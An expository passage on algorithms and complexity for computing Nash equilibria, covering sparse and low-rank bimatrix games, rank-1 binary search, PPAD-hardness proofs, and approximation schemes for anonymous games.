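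Sparsity keeps the norms of the columns of $C$ small. A column has at most $s$ non-zero entries, each of size at most 2, so its $p$-norm is at most $2s^{1/p}$. Barman takes $p = \log_2 s$ (treating $s$ as at least 4), which makes the bound 4. With $\delta = \varepsilon/2$, it is enough to try every average of $256(\log_2 s)/\varepsilon^2$ columns. The factor $\log_2 s$ replaces the $\log n$ of the general sampling theorem.

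Ignoring constants, the exponent is smaller than the general one by a factor of $(\log s)/(\log n)$. For a game with a million strategies per player, this gives:

| Non-zero entries per column of $A+B$ | Exponent, as a share of the general one |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10% |
| 32 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

The constants are large. With $s = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the algorithm averages 51,200 columns at a time. With the constants in the two proofs, its exponent is smaller than the sampling search's only when $n$ exceeds about $2\times10^{13}$.

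The linear program can return strategies with large supports, which a search over small supports would miss. In a zero-sum game $C$ is zero, so $u = 0$ is the only candidate and a single linear program is enough. To find an approximate equilibrium with a high total payoff, one adds a lower bound on $v+w$.

Barman's method also covers games that become sparse in this sense if we rescale each player's payoffs and add a constant. It works too when the columns of $A$ and the rows of $B$ are sparse but $A+B$ is not. If the game has an equilibrium in which no probability exceeds $1/m$, the factor $\log s$ falls to about $\log(s/m)$. This includes the earlier result for games that have an equilibrium with small probabilities, where $m$ is proportional to $n$.

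## Low-rank games

Barman's algorithm for sparse games tries candidates for the vector $(A+B)y$, which has $n$ coordinates. If $A+B$ has low rank, a few numbers determine this vector, so there are far fewer candidates to try. The *rank* of a matrix is the smallest number $k$ for which the matrix is a sum of $k$ matrices of the form $ab^{T}$, where $a$ is a column of numbers and $b^{T}$ is a row. Entry $(i,j)$ of $ab^{T}$ is $a_ib_j$, as in a multiplication table.

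A search over small supports always finds an equilibrium when $A$ and $B$ both have low rank, but it can fail when only $A+B$ does. Suppose that in generalised matching pennies the row player wins 1 and the column player loses 1 when they name the same action. Then $A$ is the identity matrix, which has rank $n$, but $A+B$ is zero. A linear program solves this game, but the search fails because the only equilibrium uses every strategy.

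### When both payoff matrices have low rank

Lipton and colleagues showed that if $A$ and $B$ have rank at most $k$, some exact equilibrium uses at most $k+1$ strategies per player. The proof uses the exact form of Carathéodory's theorem.

Take any equilibrium $(x^*,y^*)$. The vector $Ay^*$, which lists the row player's payoffs, is a weighted average of the columns of $A$ that $y^*$ uses. Because $A$ has rank at most $k$, these columns lie in a $k$-dimensional space. By the theorem, some mixed strategy $y'$ uses at most $k+1$ of the same columns and satisfies $Ay' = Ay^*$. The row player's payoffs are unchanged, so $x^*$ is still a best response to $y'$. The column player still uses only best responses to $x^*$, so $(x^*,y')$ is an equilibrium. Replacing $x^*$ in the same way, with the rows of $B$, gives an equilibrium $(x',y')$ in which both players use at most $k+1$ strategies.

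The bound cannot be lower. In generalised matching pennies with $k+1$ actions per player, subtracting $1/(k+1)$ from all the row player's payoffs and adding it to all the column player's gives two matrices of rank $k$. The only equilibrium still uses all $k+1$ actions.

Low rank in one payoff matrix is enough for a polynomial-time algorithm, a result that *Constant Rank Bimatrix Games are PPAD-hard* (Mehta, 2014) credits to Jugal Garg and others. In a nondegenerate game, if $A$ has rank $k$, some equilibrium uses at most $k+1$ columns, and both players use equally many strategies at every equilibrium. With $n$ strategies per player, a search over supports of at most $k+1$ strategies therefore tries at most about $n^{2(k+1)}$ pairs, which is polynomial for constant $k$ but can still be a lot. With rank 2 and 500 strategies per player, there are about 20.8 million supports of at most three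 strategies, and about $4\times10^{14}$ pairs of them.

The argument also covers matrices that are only close to low rank. Suppose changing each payoff by at most ε turns $A$ and $B$ into matrices of rank $k$. Balcan and Braverman showed that an exact equilibrium of the changed game is a well-supported 2ε-equilibrium of the original. The original game therefore has a well-supported 2ε-equilibrium with at most $k+1$ strategies per player. If the low-rank matrices are known, the same search finds it.

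Listing all equilibria is usually much harder than finding one, but low rank helps here too. Feinstein, Löhne and Rudloff (2025), in *Computing all Nash equilibria of low-rank bi-matrix games*, shrink the game before solving it. They factor $A+tB$, for some non-zero $t$, as $U\Sigma V^{T}$, where $U$ and $V$ each have $\operatorname{rank}(A+tB)$ columns. A mixed strategy $x$ then affects the payoffs only through the short vector $U^{T}x$, and $y$ only through $V^{T}y$. In the reduced game, each player chooses one of these vectors directly, from the polytope of values that mixed strategies can produce.

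The reduction works only if no information is lost in the sum $A+tB$. The columns of $A$ and $B$ together must span a space whose dimension equals the rank of $A+tB$, and so must the rows. Most of the random games tested met this condition. In one experiment with ten random games, $A$ and $B$ were 500×500 matrices of rank 2, so the reduced games were 4×4. Solving one took about ten seconds on average on a desktop computer.

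The reduced game preserves the largest sets of interchangeable equilibria and their payoffs, but the sets can have a different number of corner points. In an 8×9 example, both games had four of these sets, with 16 corner equilibria in the original game and 12 in the reduced game.

### When only the sum has low rank

Most zero-sum games have payoff matrices of high rank, as Adsul, Garg and colleagues (2010) point out in *Rank-1 Bimatrix Games*. To extend the zero-sum case instead, Ravi Kannan and Thorsten Theobald proposed classifying games by the rank of $A+B$, which is what "the rank of a game" means. Rank 0 gives the zero-sum games, and each higher rank allows more games:

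| Rank of $A+B$ | Finding an exact equilibrium | Finding an ε-equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| 1 | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| 2 | PPAD-hard, by an unpublished proof | FPTAS |
| any constant from 3 up | PPAD-hard | FPTAS |
| unrestricted | PPAD-hard | no FPTAS unless every PPAD problem is easy |

Kannan and Theobald found an FPTAS for every fixed rank. Low rank helps because the troublesome term in the sum of the players' possible gains contains only $k$ products:

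$$x^{T}(A+B)\,y = \sum_{l=1}^{k} (a_l^{T}x)(b_l^{T}y).$$

As in Barman's algorithm, guessing the factors that depend on $y$ makes this term linear in $x$, but here the only factors to guess are the $k$ values $b_l^{T}y$.

A simple scheme tries all possible values of these numbers on a grid. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the entries of $A+B$ have size at most 2. By Cramer's rule, one can choose the $a_l$ among the columns of $A+B$ so that all entries of the $b_l$ lie between −1 and 1, and then so do the unknown numbers. For each grid point $(\xi_1,\dots,\xi_k)$, with spacing $\varepsilon/(2k)$, the scheme solves the linear program

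$$\min\; v+w-\sum_{l}\xi_l\,(a_l^{T}x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad (Ay)_i\le v,\;\; (B^{T}x)_j\le w,\;\; |b_l^{T}y-\xi_l|\le\frac{\varepsilon}{4k}$$

for mixed strategies $x$ and $y$ and numbers $v$ and $w$. Rounding the $k$ numbers changes the objective by at most $\varepsilon/2$. At an exact equilibrium the true value is 0, so some grid point has a solution with value at most $\varepsilon/2$. The players' possible gains at that solution then sum to at most ε.

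The scheme solves at most $(4k/\varepsilon+1)^k$ linear programs, regardless of the number of strategies. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the bound is 401 at rank 1, about 640,000 at rank 2 and about 1.7 billion at rank 3. Mehta, surveying earlier work, also credits Noga Alon and others with a PTAS for games whose rank grows like $\log n$.

### Solving rank-1 games exactly

In a rank-1 game only one number is unknown, so binary search can find an exact equilibrium, which a grid search cannot. Adsul, Garg, Ruta Mehta and Milind Sohoni gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for these games in 2010. With Bernhard von Stengel, they developed a simpler version in *Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* (Adsul, Garg and colleagues, 2018).

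Trade can be modeled as a rank-1 game. A seller chooses a quality $a_i$ and a buyer chooses a quantity $b_j$. The buyer pays a price that may depend on both choices in any way. Production costs the seller $\alpha a_ib_j$, and the goods are worth $\beta a_ib_j$ to the buyer, with $\beta>\alpha$. The price cancels when the two payoffs are added, which leaves a matrix with entries $(\beta-\alpha)a_ib_j$, and this matrix has rank 1.

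In any rank-1 game, $A+B = ab^{T}$, so $B = -A+ab^{T}$. If the row player uses $x$, column $j$ earns the column player

$$-(A^{T}x)_j + (a^{T}x)\,b_j .$$

The row player's strategy enters the second term only through $a^{T}x$, the average of $a$ under $x$. Replacing this average with a fixed number λ changes the column player's payoffs to $-A_{ij}+\lambda b_j$ and leaves the row player's payoffs at $A_{ij}$.

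This new game is equivalent to a zero-sum game. Subtracting $\lambda b_j$ from every entry in column $j$ of the row player's matrix doesn't change the row player's best responses, because the amount is the same for every row. The row player's payoffs become $A_{ij}-\lambda b_j$, the negative of the column player's. For each $\lambda$, solving one linear program therefore gives an equilibrium $(x,y)$.

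If an equilibrium $(x,y)$ of the new game satisfies $a^{T}x = λ$, every pure strategy earns the same against $(x,y)$ in the new game as in the original, so $(x,y)$ is also an equilibrium of the original game. Conversely, every equilibrium $(x,y)$ of the original game is an equilibrium of the new game with $λ = a^{T}x$. The task is thus to find a λ for which the new game has an equilibrium with $a^{T}x = λ$.

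Such a λ must lie between the smallest and largest entries of $a$. At the lower end $a^{T}x$ is at least λ, and at the upper end it is at most λ. If each zero-sum game has only one optimal $x$, that strategy changes continuously with λ, so $a^{T}x-\lambda$ is zero for some λ in this interval. Adsul and colleagues proved that the argument also holds when there are several optimal strategies, because they always form a connected set. The algorithm tries the midpoint of the interval. If $a^{T}x$ is larger than λ, it continues in the upper half, and otherwise in the lower half.

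For a small example, take matching pennies in which the row player wins 1 when the coins match. The column player then loses 1 if both show tails but only 1/2 if both show heads, and no one wins or loses anything when the coins differ. The only non-zero entry of $A+B$ is 1/2, for heads against heads, so $a=(1/2,0)$ and $b=(1,0)$. If the row player shows heads with probability $p$, then $a^{T}x=p/2$. In the game with fixed λ, the column player loses 1 on any match but receives λ for showing heads. Heads and tails are equally good when $-p+\lambda=-(1-p)$, so $p=(1+\lambda)/2$. The search starts with the interval from 0 to 1/2:

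| λ | $p$ | $a^{T}x$ | Next interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.3125 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | 0.6875 | 0.3438 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | 0.6563 | 0.3281 | 0.3125 to 0.375 |

The values approach $\lambda=1/3$, where $p=2/3$. At this $p$, the column player in the original game loses 1/3 on average whichever side of the coin they show. The row player is indifferent when the column player shows heads half the time, so these two strategies form the equilibrium.

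Halving alone would only approach 1/3. The algorithm can stop at an exact answer because a finite number of breakpoints divide the range of λ into pieces. Within a piece, the column player's strategy stays the same and the row player's changes linearly with λ, as $p$ does in the example. In each round, a linear program checks whether the current piece contains a solution, and if it doesn't, the algorithm moves the end of the interval to the next breakpoint. In the example, the linear program would find $\lambda=1/3$ in the first round.

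Each breakpoint is a fraction with a polynomial number of digits, so no two can be closer than $2^{-q}$, where $q$ is a polynomial in the size of the input. After a polynomial number of rounds, the interval contains at most one breakpoint and the algorithm stops. Each round requires solving three or four linear programs.

The rank of a game depends on how its payoffs are written. Adding 1 to all the column player's payoffs in the example would bring them between 0 and 1 without changing the equilibria, but it would raise the rank to 2. A game of higher rank may therefore be equivalent to a rank-1 game.

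### Exponentially many equilibria

A rank-1 game can have many separate equilibria, whereas the equilibria of a zero-sum game always form a single connected set. Adsul and colleagues describe an $n\times n$ rank-1 game with $2^n-1$ separate equilibria. Fix a number $p>2$. When the row player chooses strategy $i$ and the column player chooses strategy $j$, the row player's payoff is $2p^{i+j}$ if $j>i$, $p^{2i}$ if $j=i$, and 0 if $j<i$. The column player's payoffs follow the same rule with the roles exchanged. The two payoffs therefore sum to $2p^{i+j}$, and the matrix of these sums has rank 1.

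Every non-empty set of strategies is the support of one equilibrium, with both players using the same mixture. The players can choose positive probabilities that make the strategies in the set equally good. A strategy outside the set earns 0 if the set contains no higher number. Otherwise it earns less than the next higher strategy in the set, because payoffs grow by a factor of more than 2 from one number to the next. With $p=3$ and 20 strategies, the game has 1,048,575 equilibria and payoffs as high as $3^{40}$, or about $10^{19}$.

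The binary search is still fast on such games because it needs to find only one λ with $a^{T}x=\lambda$. To find every equilibrium, one can follow the solutions from the smallest λ to the largest and record each point where this equation holds. The path may have exponentially many pieces, and Adsul and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can list the equilibria in time polynomial in their number. Such an algorithm for general games would imply P = NP, since deciding whether a game has a second equilibrium is NP-hard.

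### Why binary search fails at rank 2

Replacing one average with a parameter turns any game of rank $r$ into a family of games of rank $r-1$. One might hope to repeat the trick until only zero-sum games are left. Adsul and colleagues give a two-strategy game of rank 2 that shows what goes wrong:

| Row player's payoff, column player's payoff | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
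| Row 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |

Column 1 is always better for the column player, so the only equilibrium is row 1 and column 1. One way to split off a rank-1 part is to take $a=(-3,2)$ and $b=(1,0)$. Column 1 then gives the column player $4+\lambda$ in row 1 and $\lambda$ in row 2, while column 2 gives 0 in both rows. The equilibrium corresponds to $\lambda=-3$.

The search starts with the interval from −3 to 2 and tries $\lambda=-1/2$, where the new game has more than one equilibrium. If the solver returns row 2 and column 2, the average of $a$ is 2. This is above λ, so the search moves to the upper half of the interval, which excludes the solution at −3. It then converges to $\lambda=0$, where the average jumps from 2 to −3 without taking any value in between. The method works at rank 1 because a zero-sum game cannot have two disconnected equilibria like this. In the rank-2 example, the path of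 equilibria doubles back as λ changes.

### Hardness from rank 3 up

Mehta proved that finding an exact equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every constant rank of at least 3. She starts with a grid that has $2^m$ points on each side and a circuit that gives each point one of three colours. Rules for the colours on the boundary guarantee that some unit square has corners of all three colours, and finding such a square is PPAD-hard.

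Mehta turns the grid into a continuous function from a square region to itself, computed by a circuit that uses only addition, multiplication by constants and the maximum of two numbers. Every fixed point, a point that the function maps to itself, lies in a three-coloured square. The difficult step is reading the binary digits of a point's coordinates, because the digits jump and the circuit can compute only continuous functions. The circuit reads them correctly except near the edges of the unit squares, and it evaluates several nearby points so that these errors do not create false fixed points.

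The next step replaces the circuit with a linear program whose constraints depend on the two input coordinates, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. A gate that computes $z=\max(L,R)$ becomes the constraints $z\ge L$ and $z\ge R$, and the program minimises a weighted sum of all the gates' values. With suitable weights, every gate takes the smallest value its constraints allow, which is $\max(L,R)$.

At a fixed point, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ must equal the circuit's outputs, which are linear functions of the program's variables. Mehta substitutes these functions for the parameters, reversing the step in the rank-1 algorithm that replaced $a^{T}x$ with $\lambda$. Each substitution adds a rank-1 matrix to the sum of the payoff matrices, and turning the result into a game adds another, so the game has rank 3. Earlier hardness proofs joined many small games into a network, which produced games of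 high rank.

Mehta's method turns a function of $k$ coordinates into a game of rank $k+1$. It doesn't show that rank-2 games are hard, because it would produce them from functions of one coordinate, whose fixed points are easy to find by binary search. Adsul and colleagues showed in 2010 that solving a rank-$k$ game reduces to finding a fixed point of a function of $k$ coordinates. Rank-2 games therefore reduce to functions of two coordinates, which can be hard, but Mehta's method turns those functions into games of rank 3.

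Xi Chen, Anthi Orfanou, Dimitris Paparas and Mihalis Yannakakis addressed the missing case, rank 2, in a 2016 manuscript, *Rank 2 bimatrix games are PPAD-hard*, which was still unpublished in October 2026. In a revision of their paper, Adsul and colleagues describe the result as a claim and cite a 2019 personal communication from Chen and Paparas. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) obtained the manuscript from Chen and Yannakakis and based one of the hardness proofs in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* on it. Rank-2 games are therefore probably PPAD-hard, but few people have been able to check the proof.

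### How a hard problem can have an FPTAS

Mehta noted that this was the first PPAD-hard problem known to have an FPTAS. The two properties are compatible because an exact equilibrium requires an exponentially small ε, for which an FPTAS may take exponential time. Once ε is that small, a linear program can turn an ε-equilibrium into an exact one. For $\varepsilon=10^{-30}$, the grid scheme above would need about $10^{93}$ linear programs at rank 3. At rank 1, binary search narrows λ to that precision in about 100 rounds, since each round gains a binary digit.

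The hard games of Chen, Deng and Teng remain hard when ε is only polynomially small, so their rank must grow with the number of strategies unless every PPAD problem is easy. Mehta's games have constant rank, and the later digits of a few numbers encode the position of a three-coloured square. With $m=100$, the grid has about $10^{30}$ points on each side, and an approximate equilibrium that fixes only the first few digits gives almost no information about where the square is.

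This kind of hardness matters less when the payoffs are estimates with errors of up to ε, because a well-supported 2ε-equilibrium fits the estimates as well as an exact equilibrium does. At constant rank, an analyst can find such an approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

Anagnostides and colleagues found the same combination of an FPTAS and PPAD-hardness in a problem about *correlated equilibria*, in which a mediator privately recommends a strategy to each player and no one gains by disobeying. They also require each player's expected payoff from obeying to be the same whatever the recommendation. For a fixed number of players, their FPTAS guesses each player's payoff on a grid and solves a linear program for each guess. They proved by a reduction from rank-2 games that the problem is PPAD-hard at exponentially small error, even with two players. As with low-rank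 games, the problem becomes a linear program once a few numbers are known, and the difficulty is finding those numbers to many digits. *Path Polymatrix Games are PPAD-hard* (2020) uses Mehta's result about functions of two coordinates to prove hardness for games in which many players interact along a path, another class with an FPTAS.

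## Anonymous games

Some games with many players, like games of low rank, have structure that can make an equilibrium easier to find. In an *anonymous game*, all players choose from the same strategies, and each player's payoff depends only on their own choice and on how many of the others choose each strategy. A commuter choosing between two roads, for example, cares how many other drivers take each road but not which drivers they are. Commuters may value the same traffic differently, so each player has a separate payoff table. Many voting games, auctions and markets are also anonymous.

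### Short tables and symmetric games

Let $n$ be the number of players and $k$ the number of strategies. A player's table needs one entry for each own strategy and each way the other $n-1$ players can divide among the strategies, which makes

$$k\binom{n+k-2}{k-1}$$

entries. For 100 commuters and two roads, that is 200 entries per player and 20,000 altogether, whereas a general game of this size needs about $10^{32}$. If commuters can also stay at home, each table has 15,150 entries.

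The tables stay small only if the number of strategies $k$ is fixed. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2007), in *Computing Equilibria in Anonymous Games*, point out that any game can be made anonymous by having each player name an identity along with a strategy and penalizing those who name someone else's identity. The counts then determine which strategy each player chose, so anonymous games with many strategies are as hard to solve as general games.

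In a *symmetric game* the players also share one payoff table. Nash proved that every symmetric game has an equilibrium in which all players use the same mixed strategy, so only $k-1$ probabilities are unknown. General algorithms for polynomial equations and inequalities can find such an equilibrium exactly, in polynomial time, if $k$ is at most about $\log n$. In an anonymous game, players with different tables may need different probabilities, so there are $n(k-1)$ unknowns and the same algorithms take exponential time.

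### Only the distribution of counts matters

Suppose the others use mixed strategies. Player $i$'s expected payoff from strategy $a$ is

$$\sum_h \Pr(h)\,u_i(a,h),$$

where $h$ runs over the possible counts and $u_i$ is the player's table. The others' strategies enter only through the probabilities $\Pr(h)$. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so if the distribution of counts moves by a variation distance of δ, the expected payoff changes by at most δ.

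One can therefore start from an exact equilibrium and replace the mixed strategies with simpler ones. If the distribution that each player faces changes by at most δ, and no player uses a strategy they did not use before, the result is a well-supported 2δ-equilibrium.

The average count is not enough to guarantee this. In an example from Liu (2026), in *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation*, two opponents choose road A either with probability 1/2 each, or with probabilities 1 and 0:

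| Opponents' probabilities of choosing A | Average count | No one on A | One on A | Two on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The variation distance between these distributions is 1/2. A commuter who earns 1 only when both opponents take road A has an expected payoff of 1/4 in the first row and 0 in the second.

### Rounding the probabilities

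Rounding each probability to the nearest multiple of some fraction can also change the counts a lot. If 1,000 commuters each take road A with probability 0.001, at least one takes it 63% of the time. Rounding to the nearest 1/100 turns every probability into 0, so the road is always empty. A better method is to let 100 commuters take the road with probability 1/100 and the other 900 never take it. The average count is still 1, and the variation distance between the old and new distributions of the count is at most 0.011.

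Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved that such a rounding always exists for two strategies. For any whole number $z$, each player's probability can be replaced by a multiple of $1/z$ so that the distribution of counts changes by at most order $1/\sqrt z$, and the same holds if any one player is left out. Their proof groups the players by the size of their probabilities and approximates each group's count by a Poisson distribution, shifted where necessary. The bound does not depend on the number of players, so $z$ of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ is enough for an error of $\varepsilon$.

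Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2008), in *Discretized Multinomial Distributions and Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games*, extended the theorem to any fixed number of strategies. This is much harder because, with more than two strategies, the number of players choosing one no longer determines how many choose each of the others. They describe each player's choice as a sequence of two-way choices, group the players by the shape of this sequence, and round only the probabilities of the last choice.

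Rounding gives each player a fixed number of mixed strategies to choose from, but trying all combinations would still take exponential time. The algorithm uses anonymity again to avoid this:

1. Guess how many players use each rounded strategy.
2. For each player and each rounded strategy, remove one copy of that strategy from the guess and compute the distribution of counts that the rest produce, adding one player at a time. Check whether the strategy is nearly a best response to it.
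3. Try to assign the players to strategies that passed this check, in the guessed numbers. This is a matching problem, which a standard network-flow algorithm solves quickly.

With 100 players, two strategies and probabilities rounded to multiples of 1/10, there are about $10^{104}$ combinations of rounded strategies but only about $5\times10^{13}$ possible guesses. For fixed $z$ and $k$, the number of guesses is polynomial in $n$, so the algorithm is a PTAS. The guesses also give an *ε-cover*, a set of distributions that contains one within variation distance ε of every possible distribution of counts.

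The algorithm runs in time $n^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ when each player has two strategies. For $k$ strategies the exponent grows exponentially with $k$, and Daskalakis and Papadimitriou acknowledge that the algorithm is not practical. It also works when players fall into a few types and payoffs depend on how many players of each type choose each strategy.

### Pure equilibria when payoffs change slowly

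If one player's move hardly affects anyone else's payoff, an anonymous game has an approximate equilibrium in which no one mixes. Suppose that, for some λ, a player's payoff changes by at most λ times the sum of the absolute changes in the counts. Moving one commuter from road A to road B changes two counts by 1, so it changes any other commuter's payoff by at most 2λ. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou's 2007 paper shows that every such game with k strategies has a pure ε-equilibrium with ε of order $k^2\lambda$, which can be found in time proportional to the size of the payoff tables. Later work reduced ε to $2k\lambda$.

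For two roads, a short argument gives that bound. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the number of commuters who prefer A when $x$ of the others take it, and let $x$ be the largest number for which $\varphi(x)\ge x$. Suppose $x<n-1$. Then at most $x$ commuters prefer A when $x+1$ others take it. Everyone who prefers A at both $x$ and $x+1$ takes it, and others who prefer it at $x$ join them until $x$ commuters are on road A. The rest take road B.

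Each commuter on A sees $x-1$ others there and would prefer A if there were $x$. Each commuter on B sees $x$ others on A and would prefer B if there were $x$ or $x+1$. Everyone's choice is therefore a best response to a count that is off by at most one. Correcting the count changes the payoff from each road by at most 2λ, so no one can gain more than 4λ by switching. The same bound holds if $x=n-1$, when either everyone takes A or one commuter takes B. For example, if a single car changes payoffs by at most 0.001, no one can gain more than 0.002.

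With more than two strategies, the proof replaces the search for $x$ with Brouwer's theorem that a continuous function from a simplex to itself has a fixed point. For two strategies, Babichenko gave a process in which players switch to better replies and reach an approximate pure equilibrium in $O(n\log n)$ steps, whereas such play takes exponential time in random games with many players.

The bound gives no useful guarantee if one player can sharply change another's payoff. For example, if a road jams as soon as it has 500 cars, one more driver can lower a payoff from 1 to 0, so λ is 1/2 and the guaranteed error exceeds 1.

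### Matching moments instead of strategies

Later algorithms guess less about the players' strategies. Daskalakis's *An Efficient PTAS for Two-Strategy Anonymous Games* (2008) uses the fact that there is always an ε-equilibrium in which either $O(1/\varepsilon^3)$ players mix or all the players who mix use the same mixed strategy. This reduces the running time to a polynomial in $n$ times $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$.

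These algorithms are oblivious, like the sampling search for bimatrix games, except that they use the payoffs to assign the listed strategies to players. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved that any such algorithm that runs in time polynomial in $n$ takes time exponential in $(1/\varepsilon)^{1/3}$ on some games with two strategies and three types of players.

The proof constructs games that force each player to use a prescribed probability $p_i$. Let $\mu$ be the sum of all the $p_i$. Player $i$'s payoff from strategy 1 is the number of other players who choose it, and the payoff from strategy 0 is always $\mu-p_i$. Player $i$ is indifferent only if the others' probabilities of choosing strategy 1 sum to $\mu-p_i$. Two extra players of separate types keep the total at $\mu$, so player $i$'s probability must be $p_i$. Different lists of probabilities give games with no approximate equilibrium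 in common, so an oblivious algorithm has to try a great many lists.

The same paper gives a faster algorithm that is not oblivious. Instead of the strategies, it guesses the sums

$$\sum_i p_i,\qquad \sum_i p_i^2,\qquad \sum_i p_i^3,\ \ldots$$

which determine the moments of the count, such as its mean and variance. In Liu's example the sum of the probabilities is 1 in both rows, but the sum of their squares is 1/2 in one row and 1 in the other. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved that if two groups of players have probabilities of at most 1/2 and the first $d$ of these sums agree, the distributions of their counts are within

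$$20\,(d+1)^{1/4}\,2^{-(d+1)/2}$$

of each other, however many players there are. Matching 24 sums brings the distance below 0.01.

For each guess, the algorithm finds each player's approximate best responses, then uses dynamic programming to choose one per player so that the sums match the guess. It needs only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ sums, and its running time is a polynomial in $n$ times $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(\log^2(1/\varepsilon))}$. In 2016 two teams achieved a similar bound, quasi-polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, for any fixed number of strategies. They also proved that every ε-cover must be about as large as theirs, so faster algorithms cannot rely on covering every distribution.

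### Errors that shrink as the game grows

For an error of $1/\sqrt n$, these algorithms take quasi-polynomial time. Cheng, Diakonikolas and Stewart (2016), in *Playing Anonymous Games using Simple Strategies*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm for any error $n^{-1+\alpha}$ with fixed $\alpha>0$. It covers only the distributions that arise when every player mixes.

Every anonymous game has an ε-equilibrium in which each player gives every strategy a probability of at least $\varepsilon/(k-1)$. We can construct one from a modified game in which a player who chooses a strategy plays it with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise plays one of the others at random. If the players follow an exact equilibrium of the modified game in the original game, making the same random errors on purpose, each could gain at most ε by avoiding the errors.

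If every player chooses each of two strategies with probability at least $\varepsilon$, the number of players choosing a given strategy has variance at least $n\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. For 10,000 players and $\varepsilon=0.01$ this is 99, so the count is spread over dozens of values and its distribution is close to a bell curve. The mean and variance determine the bell curve, and a few more moments correct the small remaining difference. If $\varepsilon=n^{-c}$ with $c<1$, Cheng and colleagues need moments only up to degree $(2+2c)/(1-c)$, which is 6 for $c=1/2$ and 38 for $c=0.9$. This degree does not depend on $n$, so trying all values of the moments on a grid takes polynomial time, but the degree of the polynomial grows rapidly as $c$ approaches 1.

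Deliberate mixing also gives a simpler algorithm. If every player plays their chosen strategy with probability $1-\delta$ and mixes uniformly over the others with probability $\delta$, the randomness smooths out jumps in the payoffs, and $\lambda$ falls to about $1/\sqrt{n\delta}$ for fixed $k$. The smoothed game then has an approximate pure equilibrium, which gives an approximate equilibrium of the original game where each player rarely departs from one main strategy. The total error is about $\delta+1/\sqrt{n\delta}$, and choosing $\delta=n^{-1/3}$ makes it about $n^{-1/3}$.

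### The threshold at 1/n

Cheng and colleagues showed that anonymous games would have an FPTAS if a polynomial-time algorithm achieved an error of $n^{-c}$ for even one constant $c>1$. As in bimatrix games, one can turn an $\varepsilon^2/(4n)$-equilibrium into a well-supported ε-equilibrium, so the algorithm would give well-supported equilibria with an error of about $n^{-(c-1)/2}$. To solve a small game more accurately, one can add dummy players who always choose strategy 1 and subtract them from the counts when computing the real players' payoffs. The error shrinks as dummies are added, and the number needed to reach an error of ε is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$.

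They conjectured that ETH for PPAD rules out an FPTAS, and in October 2026 Liu proved this for three or more strategies. Under that assumption, finding a $1/n$-equilibrium with three strategies takes time $n^{(\log n)^{1-o(1)}}$, even if all payoffs are multiples of $1/(4n)$. The known algorithms nearly match this. The difficulty now depends on the error as follows:

| Error | Two strategies | Any fixed number from three up |
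|---|---|---|
| constant, or $n^{-a}$ with $a<1$ | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| $1/n$ | quasi-polynomial time is enough | quasi-polynomial time is enough, and necessary under ETH for PPAD |
| $2^{-n^c}$ for any fixed $c>0$ | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| none | open | FIXP-complete |

Liu's theorems do not rule out an FPTAS for two strategies.

### How counts can single out one player

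Hardness proofs store numbers in the players' probabilities and need payoffs that respond to one particular player's number. Anonymous payoffs make this difficult because the distribution of counts stays the same if two opponents swap strategies. The proofs get around this by making the players use different known probabilities, so that they can be told apart.

Here is a small case of a method that Liu uses. Two opponents can stay at home or drive on road A or B. Suppose the game's incentives make the first drive with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 3/4. When they drive, they choose road B with unknown probabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. A third player has these payoffs:

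| What the opponents do | Payoff |
|---|---|
| only one drives, on road B | −4 |
| both drive, one of them on road B | 4 |
| both drive, both on road B | 8 |
| anything else | 0 |

The probability that only one opponent drives and takes road B is $\theta_1/8+3\theta_2/8$. Both drive with probability 3/8, and then $\theta_1+\theta_2$ of them take road B on average. The expected payoff is therefore

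$$-4\left(\frac{\theta_1}{8}+\frac{3\theta_2}{8}\right)+4\cdot\frac38\,(\theta_1+\theta_2)=\theta_1 .$$

The second opponent's choice of road cancels out, even though the payoffs depend only on how many opponents choose each road. Changing the entries −4, 4 and 8 to 4, −4/3 and −8/3 gives $\theta_2$ instead.

This method loses accuracy. Payoffs between −4 and 8 must be rescaled to the interval from 0 to 1, which divides every incentive by 12. The payoffs needed to tell the labels apart grow rapidly with the number of players, and players in an approximate equilibrium can ignore the tiny incentives that remain after rescaling.

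Chen, Durfee and Orfanou (2014), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games*, used exponentially small labels to prove the first hardness result, for seven strategies and exponentially small errors. Cheng and colleagues noted that five strategies are enough. In the game at the centre of the proof, each of $n$ main players chooses between strategies $s$ and $t$. Let $x_i$ be the probability that player $i$ chooses $s$, and let $\delta=2^{-n}$. Two extra players ensure that $t$ pays twice the product of all the $x_j$. Strategy $s$ pays player $i$ a fixed amount $\kappa=\delta^1\delta^2\cdots\delta^n$, plus $\delta^i$ if all the other main players choose $s$. Player $i$ is indifferent when

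$$\delta^i\prod_{j\ne i}x_j+\kappa \;=\; 2\prod_j x_j ,$$

and the only equilibrium has $x_i=\delta^i$ for every $i$. With ten main players, the smallest label is $2^{-100}$.

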